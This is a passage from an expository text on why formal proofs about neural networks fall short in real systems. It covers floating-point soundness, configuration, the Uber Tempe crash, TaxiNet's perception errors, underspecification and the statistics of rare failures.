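One remedy is to prove robustness in a slightly larger ball than the one you intend to rely on. Jia and Rinard warn that this margin guarantees nothing by itself, since a network can amplify its own rounding errors. They built a network for which CROWN's result was wrong on all five implementations. A margin is probably still worth having for a network that nobody has tampered with, but an engineer needs a bound on the rounding error of the implementation in use to know how wide the margin must be.

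### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact, real-number output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network might compute, under any precision, rounding and order of addition the deployment allows.

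Many verifiers also calculate in floating point, and the rigorous ones round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes them theoretically sound, because their bounds contain the exact answer, but not practically sound, because the bounds can miss the number a computer produces when it adds in a different order. For example, take a double-precision sum of 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. From left to right, the running total reaches 512, then 2^53 + 512, and finally 512 again. No step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic in this order gives the single value 512, which is correct. But if the computer starts with 2^53 and adds the ones individually, rounding removes every one of them, and the final result is 0, which is outside the verifier's bound.

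Szász and colleagues used sums like this to test verifiers. They added a neuron to a digit classifier whose output depends on how the computer carries out the sum. Depending on the result, the network's accuracy on the test digits is either a normal 98.11% or 0.11%. A practically sound verifier should not certify any digit for such a network, because some deployments will mislabel it.

They ran eight verifiers on 100 digits, including one of them in three different set-ups, for a total of ten set-ups.

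| Test network | What a verifier must take into account | Set-ups that missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Deployment at a different precision from the verifier's own | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Interval arithmetic from left to right reveals the fault | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Interval arithmetic reveals it in every order except left to right | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | Interval arithmetic reveals it only if the very large number comes first or second | 10 of 10 |

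MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN missed the fault in Order2. α,β-CROWN, which uses β-CROWN as one of its methods, won the 2026 competition, but these tests do not cover the 2026 version. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two refinements of them detected the fault, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. These tools may have used wider intervals or happened to add numbers in a different order.

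Faults also appeared in real deployments. Szász and colleagues ran the networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (the number of pictures processed at once). With PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1 mislabelled almost every digit when given one picture at a time, but worked normally when given ten. With the other library, Flux, on an ordinary processor, it worked normally with one picture and mislabelled almost every digit with ten. None of the eight environments triggered the fault in Order3.

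Szász and colleagues tested specially built networks on ordinary pictures, whereas Jia and Rinard tested ordinary networks on specially chosen pictures. Neither study measured how often rounding overturns a proof when both the network and the picture are ordinary. This is probably rare if the proof leaves a margin much larger than the rounding error. It may also be harmless when the output is a quantity. A cart that brakes with a force of 0.4999999 instead of 0.5 stops in practically the same place, but a classifier that crosses a boundary gives a different label. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry, because a proof from any of the ten set-ups could miss a deliberate fault.

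Practical soundness needs more computation because it has to cover so many possible calculations. Ignoring swaps of the two numbers in a single addition, three numbers can be added in three ways and ten numbers in 34,459,425. A practically sound verifier must bound the smallest and largest results over all the ways that the deployment permits. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the smallest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard, as earlier researchers had proved for a similar problem.

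Verification is much easier if the deployed program always calculates in the same way. The verifier can then use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and interval arithmetic becomes sound in practice. But the guarantee would cover only that way of calculating, so a new library, processor or batch size could invalidate it. Jia and Rinard suggest instead restricting weights and intermediate values to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the accumulated error. They note that there is less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

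The original proof still holds for the real-number function, but extending it to the running program requires either an error bound for the implementation or a verifier that models the implementation exactly.

### Configuration

A program's configuration is the settings that determine which weights, inputs, libraries and thresholds it uses. According to Sculley and colleagues, a mature system may have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and engineers often treat testing the configuration as an afterthought.

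Changing one number outside a verified module can make the system unsafe. Suppose a verifier has proved that an obstacle detector gives a score of at least 0.8 for every input in X, and the car brakes when the score is above 0.7. To reduce false alarms, an engineer raises the threshold to 0.85. The module has not changed and the proof is still valid, but the car no longer brakes for an obstacle with a score of 0.82. Sculley and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model learns from new data and the threshold engineers set by hand no longer suits it.

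Settings also determine which parts of a program run. Developers often test alternatives by adding optional branches to the live program, and these can remain long after the experiment ends. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. No verified network failed in that case, but a forgotten branch could bypass a verified module, and the proof would then apply to a module that no longer controls the system.

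Configuration errors are often easier to prevent than rounding errors. Sculley and colleagues recommend reviewing settings as carefully as code, displaying the differences between two configurations, and checking basic facts automatically. One such check could compare the weights the program loads with those the verifier examined. This would directly support premise 1, but it would not establish whether a threshold is right.

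### Code that uses the output

People usually write a specification with a particular use in mind. An error of at most 1 metre in the distance module may be good enough for a car that starts braking early. Another team could find the same estimates in a log and use them for parking, where an error of 1 metre is far too large. The proof applies to every estimate they read, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough for parking.

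Sculley and colleagues call such a program an undeclared consumer, because it uses a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. The owners may later change the model in a way that suits the uses they know about but harms this one. Restricting access to the output is an effective precaution because every new user then has to ask for it.

Two programs can also affect each other with no connection in the code, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop. Their example is a pair of stock-market models at different investment companies. A bug in one may change what it buys and sells, which moves prices and so changes the other model's inputs. A guarantee about the second model still holds if those inputs stay in X, but its owners can't show from their own code that they will. This is a closed loop like that of the aircraft networks, except that it also includes another company's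 software.

### Why improving one model can worsen the whole

It is tempting to think that a better module, or one with a stronger guarantee, can at worst leave the system as it was. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use a system that writes captions for photographs to explain why this is wrong. It has three learned models:

- A visual detector produces a list of words for things that may be in the picture, each with a confidence score.
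- A language model, which does not receive the picture, turns these words into 500 plausible sentences.
- A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

One photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly includes "computer" in its list, and the system produces a caption about a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. When people correct the list, the new caption describes a person with glasses holding the bear, although there is no person in the photograph. The language model assigns a low probability to a bear with glasses, so it adds someone more likely to be wearing them.

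The example comes from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who paid online workers to correct the models' outputs for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system and had workers judge the resulting captions. Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's objects raised this to 69.1%, but correcting its activities (words such as "holding") lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting the objects alone. These declines of 7 and 11 captions in 1,000 could be due to chance, so the individual photographs are better evidence that a correction can do harm.

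Correcting the ranker helped most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter more. With the ranker corrected, 73.6% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting all three models together raised this to 86.9%.

Kästner and colleagues trace the problem to missing specifications. In a program that computes taxes, each part is either right or wrong for the input it receives. Correcting one part may expose a mistake that was already in another. Developers of learned models mostly measure average accuracy, and the average accuracies of separate parts do not combine in this way.

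Suppose three classifiers vote on ten pictures with two possible labels. Classifier A is wrong on pictures 1, 2 and 3, B on 4, 5 and 6, and C on 7, 8 and 9. No picture gets more than one wrong vote, so the majority is always right. Replacing A with a version that is wrong only on pictures 4 and 5 raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%. But B is also wrong on those two pictures, so the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can happen when models work as a group.

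If the new A had made mistakes only on pictures that the old A also got wrong, the vote could not have become worse. A guarantee about individual cases is therefore more useful for a voting system than one about the average. The captioning system would need more than a guarantee about individual cases, because its language model can produce a worse sentence from a better list of words.

Conventional software has similar problems, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. In a house with separate controls for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows, each controller may work as designed while the fan blows the warm air out of an open window. But engineers who build with learned models have weaker specifications to help them foresee such interactions, and a system may contain many models. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, which Kästner and colleagues cite, has 18.

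### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's system was controlling the car, the road was dry and there was street lighting. The accident is relevant here because it depended heavily on what the surrounding code did with the detection results, although nobody had claimed a formal proof about any module in the car.

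Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reports that the radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The system initially classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. Smart Cities Dive reports that these changes left the system unable to predict her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

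The system recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after it first detected her. By then, software limits on braking also mattered, because the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision (KPBS, 2019). Braking this late can still greatly reduce the speed of impact. The imaginary car in the previous section was also 1.2 seconds from the lorry when its delayed braking began, and it lost four-fifths of its speed before the impact.

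The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but the NTSB found that she had been looking away from the road for an extended period. The safety argument therefore depended on the assumption, under premise 3, that the human was attentive, which was false that evening.

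A proof of local robustness would have done little to prevent this sequence. As a car approaches someone, the sensor readings change by far more than such a proof covers, so the label could still have switched from one moment to the next.

A classifier that always recognised pedestrians would have been more useful, but might not have been enough. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted by Fortune, so the path prediction might have failed even with the correct label. Better tracking code could have helped without any change to the classifier, since an object moving towards the car's lane is a danger whatever it is. After extensive changes to the whole self-driving system, Uber told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, the revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

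### Analysing the program and the network together

If the danger lies in the connection between the network and the code around it, the natural response is to verify them together. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) did this for a program in C, a language common in control software.

The test problem, Racetrack, is a small driving game on a grid. At each step, the program gives the network the vehicle's position, speed and distances to obstacles and goals, and the network chooses an acceleration. The program then moves the vehicle and checks for a crash. The aim is to prove that, from a given starting square, the vehicle always reaches a goal within 50 steps without hitting anything. To make the problem harder, the program may ignore the network and apply no acceleration, so each start has many possible journeys.

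The analysis uses abstract interpretation, which extends the idea of interval arithmetic to whole programs. It tracks sets of possible values through the code, going around each loop until the sets stop changing. When it reaches the call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to a neural-network verifier, so the surrounding code determines which inputs the verifier must consider. The verifier returns a set of possible actions, and the analysis continues through the rest of the code, which must handle all of them.

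This exchange made a clear difference. When Christakis and colleagues analysed the C program alone, they had to assume that the network might return any acceleration, and they could not prove the required properties. With the joint analysis, they succeeded for most starting squares on three maps. (The vehicle may also be safe from some of the other squares, because the analysis covers more possibilities than can actually occur.)

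The method deals directly with some of the problems above. If a programmer changed the units of an input or sent the output to the wrong place, the analysis would cover the altered code, and a proof of the old property would probably fail. But the scale is modest, with a program of about 400 lines and a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. Analysing a single starting square took 12 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the map. Only 16% to 30% of that time went on the neural network, so in this case the surrounding code took longer to analyse.

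The connection between the two analyses also has to preserve the network's exact choices. Suppose the network can choose only move 1 or move 7. If the program analysis can represent only an unbroken range, it has to treat every move from 1 to 7 as possible, and one of the extra moves may lead to a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can keep such possibilities separate. They also had to add special treatment of arrays, and they wrote the program with whole numbers because floating-point variables are difficult for most program analysers.

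The network itself still used floating point. One of the verifiers connected to the program was ERAN, in its DeepPoly form. DeepPoly is among the tools that later missed the precision and Order3 faults, so a joint proof that relies on it can have the same gap between the exact function and the deployed one. Each proof covers only one version of the program and one set of weights, so the team would have to repeat the analysis after retraining the network or changing the code.

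For larger systems, engineers can instead state what each part assumes about the others and check the parts separately. The analysis can cover Racetrack's road, obstacles and vehicle motion completely because, unlike a real car's, they are all part of the C program.

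## What incomplete training data does to a guarantee

The developers of a camera network for a real car cannot list every situation the car will meet, as Racetrack's programmers could for their vehicle, so they collect example pictures. They use some for training, others for testing, and often the same collection to decide what a verifier should prove. Premise 2, which concerns the choice of inputs and of the property to prove, therefore depends on the collection.

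Incomplete training data can still matter after a proof, even though the proof covers every input in X, including inputs that nobody collected, and holds for the network's weights however training arrived at them. It matters little for the aircraft networks, whose inputs are five numbers with known ranges. Bak and Tran could search the whole range, so they would have found any collision caused by a gap in the training data. With pictures, people can't describe X and Y exactly, so they rely on data to choose them. A gap in the data can then become a gap in the specification, which verification does not check for.

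### Certified accuracy and an overturned lorry

Most proofs about image classifiers are proofs of local robustness. Developers summarise them as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the correct label to every input within a set distance of the picture. Although each of these results is proven, certified accuracy is a statistic about the test set, so it gives no information about situations missing from that set.

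Suppose the certified accuracy is 66%, and one in a thousand pictures in operation shows a kind of situation that the test set lacks. The certified accuracy in operation is then 65.9% (0.999 × 66%) if the verifier fails on all of these pictures, and 66.0% if it succeeds on all of them. A test set of 10,000 pictures is too small to reveal this difference, even if it includes such pictures in the right proportion, because chance alone typically moves its score by about half a percentage point.

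A network trained on pictures of thousands of upright lorries and many bridges, but no overturned lorries, might label an overturned lorry lying across a motorway as a bridge. In this example, it gives "bridge" a score of 9 and "lorry", the runner-up, a score of 4. A verifier proves that changing every colour value by up to two brightness steps cannot move any score by more than 1, so "bridge" stays at 8 or above and every other label stays at 5 or below. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, different pictures fall within that range, and the proof guarantees that the network mislabels all of them as "bridge".

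The developers don't have this picture in their test set with the label "lorry". If they did, they would have found the mistake without a verifier, and it would count as a failure in certified accuracy. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) suggest checking robustness during driving, among other safeguards. They expect networks to be right more often on pictures that pass the check, which is plausible on average, but the picture of the lorry would also pass, so the check would not catch this mistake.

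In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for makers of autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan object that the size of the balls is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the pictures that need one. They find it unclear what assurance, if any, these proofs provide. This seems slightly too harsh, since the proofs do exclude some errors near known pictures. But making the balls bigger would not solve the problem, because fog can change most of a picture's colour values by dozens of steps, and a ball large enough to include the foggy version of a street would also include pictures that show something else.

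The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a similar point about weather and suggests a better choice of X. Developers could train a generative model to produce realistic changes, such as fog, and verify the network on everything the model can produce. The proof would then cover more relevant pictures. But the generative model is also trained on data, and if that data has no pictures of fog at night, X may not include any.

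### The missing specification for perception

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, just as Goodloe's developers could not define a hummingbird. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that engineers cannot turn the specification of a vehicle's perception system into constraints that a verifier can prove. In practice, labelled examples take the place of a specification, and the National Academies state that machine-learning components "are specified by their training data".

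Training examples specify the right answer for a finite number of inputs, and training determines what the network does with all the others. Those other answers may still be right, since people use learning to get sensible answers for new inputs. A network may well recognise a pedestrian in a yellow poncho even if no training picture contains one. But without a specification that covers that case, a verifier cannot check whether the answer is correct.

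Engineers of conventional software usually write the specification separately from the program, so verification tends to expose a mistake in either one. But a perception network's specification often comes from the same data as its weights. Suppose a company photographs the roads of a city without trams and divides the pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets lack trams, and so does any specification based on them. The network may mishandle trams, but testing and verification will both give good results. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that neural networks depend heavily on "complete" and "correct" sets of examples (their quotation marks).

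### Assumptions estimated from data

Even a proof about the whole system may depend on a measured number. The car in the example about delay stops in time if the distance module's error is at most 1 metre and the brakes act at once. Suppose the 1-metre bound is unproven and is just the largest error in several thousand daytime pictures, rounded up. The calculation is correct, but its assumption is false if the error reaches 3 metres at night. The car then has only 24 metres in which to brake, and it hits the lorry at 4 metres per second.

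In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov and colleagues trained neural-network controllers for a small racing car in a simulator and proved that they steered safely in the simulated environment. The car measured its distance from the walls with a laser scanner. On a real track, it drove safely about 90% of the time when all reflective surfaces were covered, but crashed more often when they were uncovered. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams, so the scanner registered gaps where there were walls, and the model used in the proof did not include these false gaps.

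Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to repair this by learning the faults from real scans. They trained a classifier to predict which beams would go missing at each position, added it to the ideal model of the scanner, and proved that the car was safe with these faults if another network first cleaned up the scans. This clearly improves on assuming a perfect scanner, but the fault model was fitted to scans from one environment, and a new metal door could produce faults that it does not predict. Waite and colleagues say that such a model needs statistical evaluation too. They could bound its typical effect on the car's steering, but they leave adding that bound to the proof for future work.

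### How TaxiNet's errors enter a proof

Boeing developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. Păsăreanu and colleagues, most of them from NASA and universities, wanted to know how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees away from the line. Instead of modelling the camera and all 24 layers of the network, they replaced both with a table of probabilities:

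1. Divide the distance from the line into five zones and the heading into three (straight, left and right).
2. Run the network on 11,108 pictures with known positions and count how often it gives each answer for each true position. The resulting table is a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each row by its total to get probabilities.
4. Combine these with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and have a program calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

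This is the confusion matrix for the heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The first two steps can be calculated by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network may wrongly estimate that it is pointing left, in which case the controller usually turns it right. Across all possible combinations of estimates, the total probability that the controller continues straight is 0.61, that it turns right 0.27, and that it turns left 0.12.

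After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network puts it on the centre line (probability 0.339) and pointing left (0.107), the controller turns right again and the heading exceeds 35 degrees. Including some much rarer combinations, the total probability of a second right turn is 0.037. The probability of breaking the heading limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

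Most of that 1% comes from the 211 pictures in which the aircraft pointed right but the network predicted left. If the collection had contained half as many of these, the result would have been close to 0.5%, even with the same network and taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures are an independent sample from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing that assumption to future research.

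Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which allow for the limited number of pictures. They left out any mistake that never occurred in the data, such as answering "right" when the aircraft points left, because including these cases slowed the calculation severely. With no such mistake in 2,101 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700 at 95% confidence. In the one comparison they could complete, including these cases made very little difference. That is reassuring about chance variation in the sample, but if the pictures came from the wrong conditions, the interval would be around the wrong value.

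The closed loop makes the problem worse because a steering error can move the aircraft to a position where the network is less accurate and there is less evidence about how often it errs. The collection has 4,084 pictures from the central zone but only 398 from the zone farthest to the left. The network identifies the zone correctly in 84% of the central pictures but only 25% of the far-left ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues say this may be because it was trained mainly on aircraft near the centre line.

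Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of pictures matters in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line within 40 steps, assuming it starts on the line and pointing straight along it at least 90% of the time. The worst-case probability was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

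With all the pictures pooled, the answer was 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The pooled model draws the light afresh at every step, as if somebody kept switching the sun on and off. A team with only bright pictures would have reported 3.0% and would have had no reason in its own data to doubt it. (The aircraft models are very coarse, so none of these figures estimates the risk of a real Boeing system.)

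In the slides for a talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu responds to the question of unrepresentative data by saying that the system should at least be safe in the average case. This is a sensible minimum, because a system that fails on its own developers' pictures needs more work, whatever the pictures leave out. A good result is weaker evidence than a failure, because it depends on the pictures being representative. The slides also describe an analysis that allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and generates the assumptions under which the aircraft would stay safe. That approach belongs with the discussion of contracts.

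### Four different problems with data

Coverage gaps, distribution shift and underspecification have different causes and need different remedies, though people often describe all three as a shortage of data. A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in operation but is absent, or almost absent, from the training and test data. Distribution shift is broader and means that situations occur at different frequencies in operation than in the data. Underspecification means that the data and the training method don't determine which of several different networks training will produce.

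| Problem | Example for TaxiNet | Would more pictures from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The 67.5% in the table could be off by about 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Distribution shift | The airport has more dark hours than the collection | No, but reweighting known conditions may |
| Coverage gap | The collection has no pictures of a snow-covered taxiway | No |
| Underspecification | Two training runs score the same on the test pictures but behave differently in snow | Usually not |

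A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The margin of 1 percentage point also assumes that the 7,035 pictures are independent, and it would be wider if many of them were neighbouring frames from the same video.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They introduce the idea with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference.

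For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. The first pair gives R = 3 and a peak of 30%, and the second gives R = 1.4 and a peak of less than 5%. The early data cannot show which forecast is right, even though there is nothing wrong with the data or the equations.

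To see whether the same thing happens in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

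The size of the effect varied. When the team made the pictures much brighter, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger classifier trained on far more data did much better on pixelated pictures and varied less between runs, but its accuracy on low-contrast pictures still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. More data and larger models may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

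Later work has found the same pattern in other fields. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, six training runs differed by only 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on recordings similar to the training data. On a different collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that had scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst. Six runs are too few to show how often this happens. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they claim that one model is better than another, because results vary with the seed.

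A verifier can tell two such networks apart if the specification covers inputs on which they differ. If it covers only small balls around the test pictures, both may pass with similar certified accuracy, though D'Amour and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy. Their results suggest that developers can partly address this by adding tests for expected conditions, such as pixelation or unfamiliar cameras, and choosing a network that passes them. Because many networks do equally well on the ordinary test, developers can often do this without losing ordinary accuracy. This works only for conditions that somebody thinks to test.

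### What a generalization bound promises

Learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, known as a generalization bound, which needs no formal definition of a pedestrian. For a network tested on n independent examples that played no part in its training, a standard version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If a network is wrong on 5% of 10,000 test pictures and δ is 0.05, the last term is 0.012, so the average error is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence. Bounds that use the error on the training data are looser because they must account for the fact that the network was trained to fit that data.

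This bound is useful, and it applies to networks far too large for a verifier, but it limits only the average error. It would still hold if the network were wrong on every picture taken at dusk, as long as those pictures made up no more than 6.2% of the total and the network made few other mistakes. It also counts a missed pedestrian and a misread billboard as one error each.

The bound also applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the test examples. The National Academies warn that this kind of learning theory no longer holds when the distribution changes, which they regard as inevitable in real applications. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same error on ordinary pictures, so they would have had almost the same bound, but neither the error nor the bound would have shown which copy would handle pixelated pictures best. In a closed loop, the network itself may even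 change the distribution, as TaxiNet does when it steers the aircraft away from the centre line.

### Requirements for the data

Safety engineers have a good reply to much of this. If the data act as the specification, engineers should set requirements for them as they would for any other specification. The National Academies recommend this approach. Developers would collect some initial data and analyse how the data vary. Separately, they would list possible sources of variation in the operating domain (the conditions in which they intend the system to work). The two analyses would determine what to collect next. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, similarly treats data sets as engineering products with their own requirements and checks.

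In this approach, the data is complete only relative to a description of the operating domain. A team might argue that it has listed the conditions that affect the camera, divided each into classes, and collected enough pictures of every relevant combination of classes, and that the network performs acceptably on each combination. Another engineer can then dispute any of these claims, for instance by asking why the list omits wet paint.

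Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations that the training data must cover. With four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five kinds of surface and 15 combinations of position and heading, TaxiNet would need pictures in 1,200 categories. Its 11,108 pictures would provide about nine per category, even if they were spread evenly. One more factor with ten values would leave fewer than one per category. Developers can reduce the work by covering only pairs of factors, but they may miss combinations of three or four. Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. A dataset could include many examples of each of these factors but none with all four together.

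With separate data for each condition, developers no longer need to know how often each one will occur. Watson and colleagues showed that, for any sequence of bright and dark periods of 20 steps each, an aircraft starting from suitable positions has a probability of error within k periods of at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)^k. For two periods this is 52%, far too high for any airport, but the method would give a useful bound for a network that worked better in the dark. The National Academies propose a similar aim for training, to keep the risk below a tolerable level across a range of possible frequencies. Both proposals deal with distribution shift among known conditions, but neither covers a condition missing from the list.

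No amount of data from the listed conditions can show that the list is complete. The National Academies acknowledge that it is hard to anticipate what will be new in an open environment, and they call for research on better tools for specifying and collecting data. Rueß and Burton similarly object that it is unclear how anyone would determine whether the car industry's large collections of driving scenarios are sufficient.

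When engineers know what the training data lacks, they can restrict the system's use instead of collecting more data. If TaxiNet's developers have no pictures of snow, they can forbid its use in snow. The airport then has to enforce the rule, which is easy when snow is forecast and harder when there is a patch of ice that nobody has reported.

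## Why rare, high-impact events escape both data and testing

Developers can miss an important event even if they collect their examples at random from exactly the conditions in which the system will work. If the event occurs in a fraction p of situations, the probability that it is absent from n independent examples is

(1 − p)^n.

If an event occurs in one of every million examples on average, the chance that a sample of one million independent examples doesn't include it is 37%. The chance is still 5% with three million examples, and it is 99% with 10,000, the size of many test sets.

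A failure this rare has almost no effect on accuracy. A network that gets every one-in-a-million case wrong loses 0.0001 percentage points. But if each failure costs 10 million dollars, the expected loss is 10 dollars per decision. A mistake that occurs in 1% of decisions and costs 10 cents lowers accuracy 10,000 times as much, but its expected cost is a tenth of a cent per decision. A team that ranks its problems by their effect on accuracy would fix the 10-cent mistake first.

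Training favours common cases too, because it usually minimises average error. The National Academies observe that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to examples where errors do more harm, but weighting can't help with events missing from the training data.

Rare events can also be common as a group. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs one time in a million. Together they make up 1% of all situations. A million examples will miss about 3,700 of these kinds, and the finished system will encounter one of the missed kinds about once in every 270 situations.

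### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. To find a limit, let U be the failure rate at which a clean record has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small U, ln(1 − U) is almost exactly −U, so U ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. The system can still have failures that the tests didn't find. For example, most batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between vertically closing aircraft contained no collision, although the networks could cause one.

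Aviation engineers often aim for at most 10^-9 failures per hour. By the rule of three, a test of that target needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same argument about conventional software for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets that target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, which is over a million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running together.

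Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure probability per input, which fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli also considered tests that run faster than real time. They calculated that a system with one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They saw little hope of this for flight controllers, which receive ten or more inputs every second. Growth in computing power has since weakened this part of their argument. A company with 10,000 processors, each simulating driving at 100 times real speed, could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the value of those hours would depend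 on whether the simulator produced the right situations in the right proportions.

Real driving avoids that question, but it is slow. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

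Proving an improvement takes even longer. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If they are 5% safer, the test needs 215 billion miles.

Counting crashes instead of deaths would require fewer test miles, since crashes are far more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the report, estimated from its graph that 1 million miles without a crash would be enough. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) answered in the same discussion that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Bensalem and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a network's failure probability, which weights each input by how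 often it occurs in operation. A crash rate measured over a million miles of dry suburban roads could therefore be wrong for a country with icy mountain passes.

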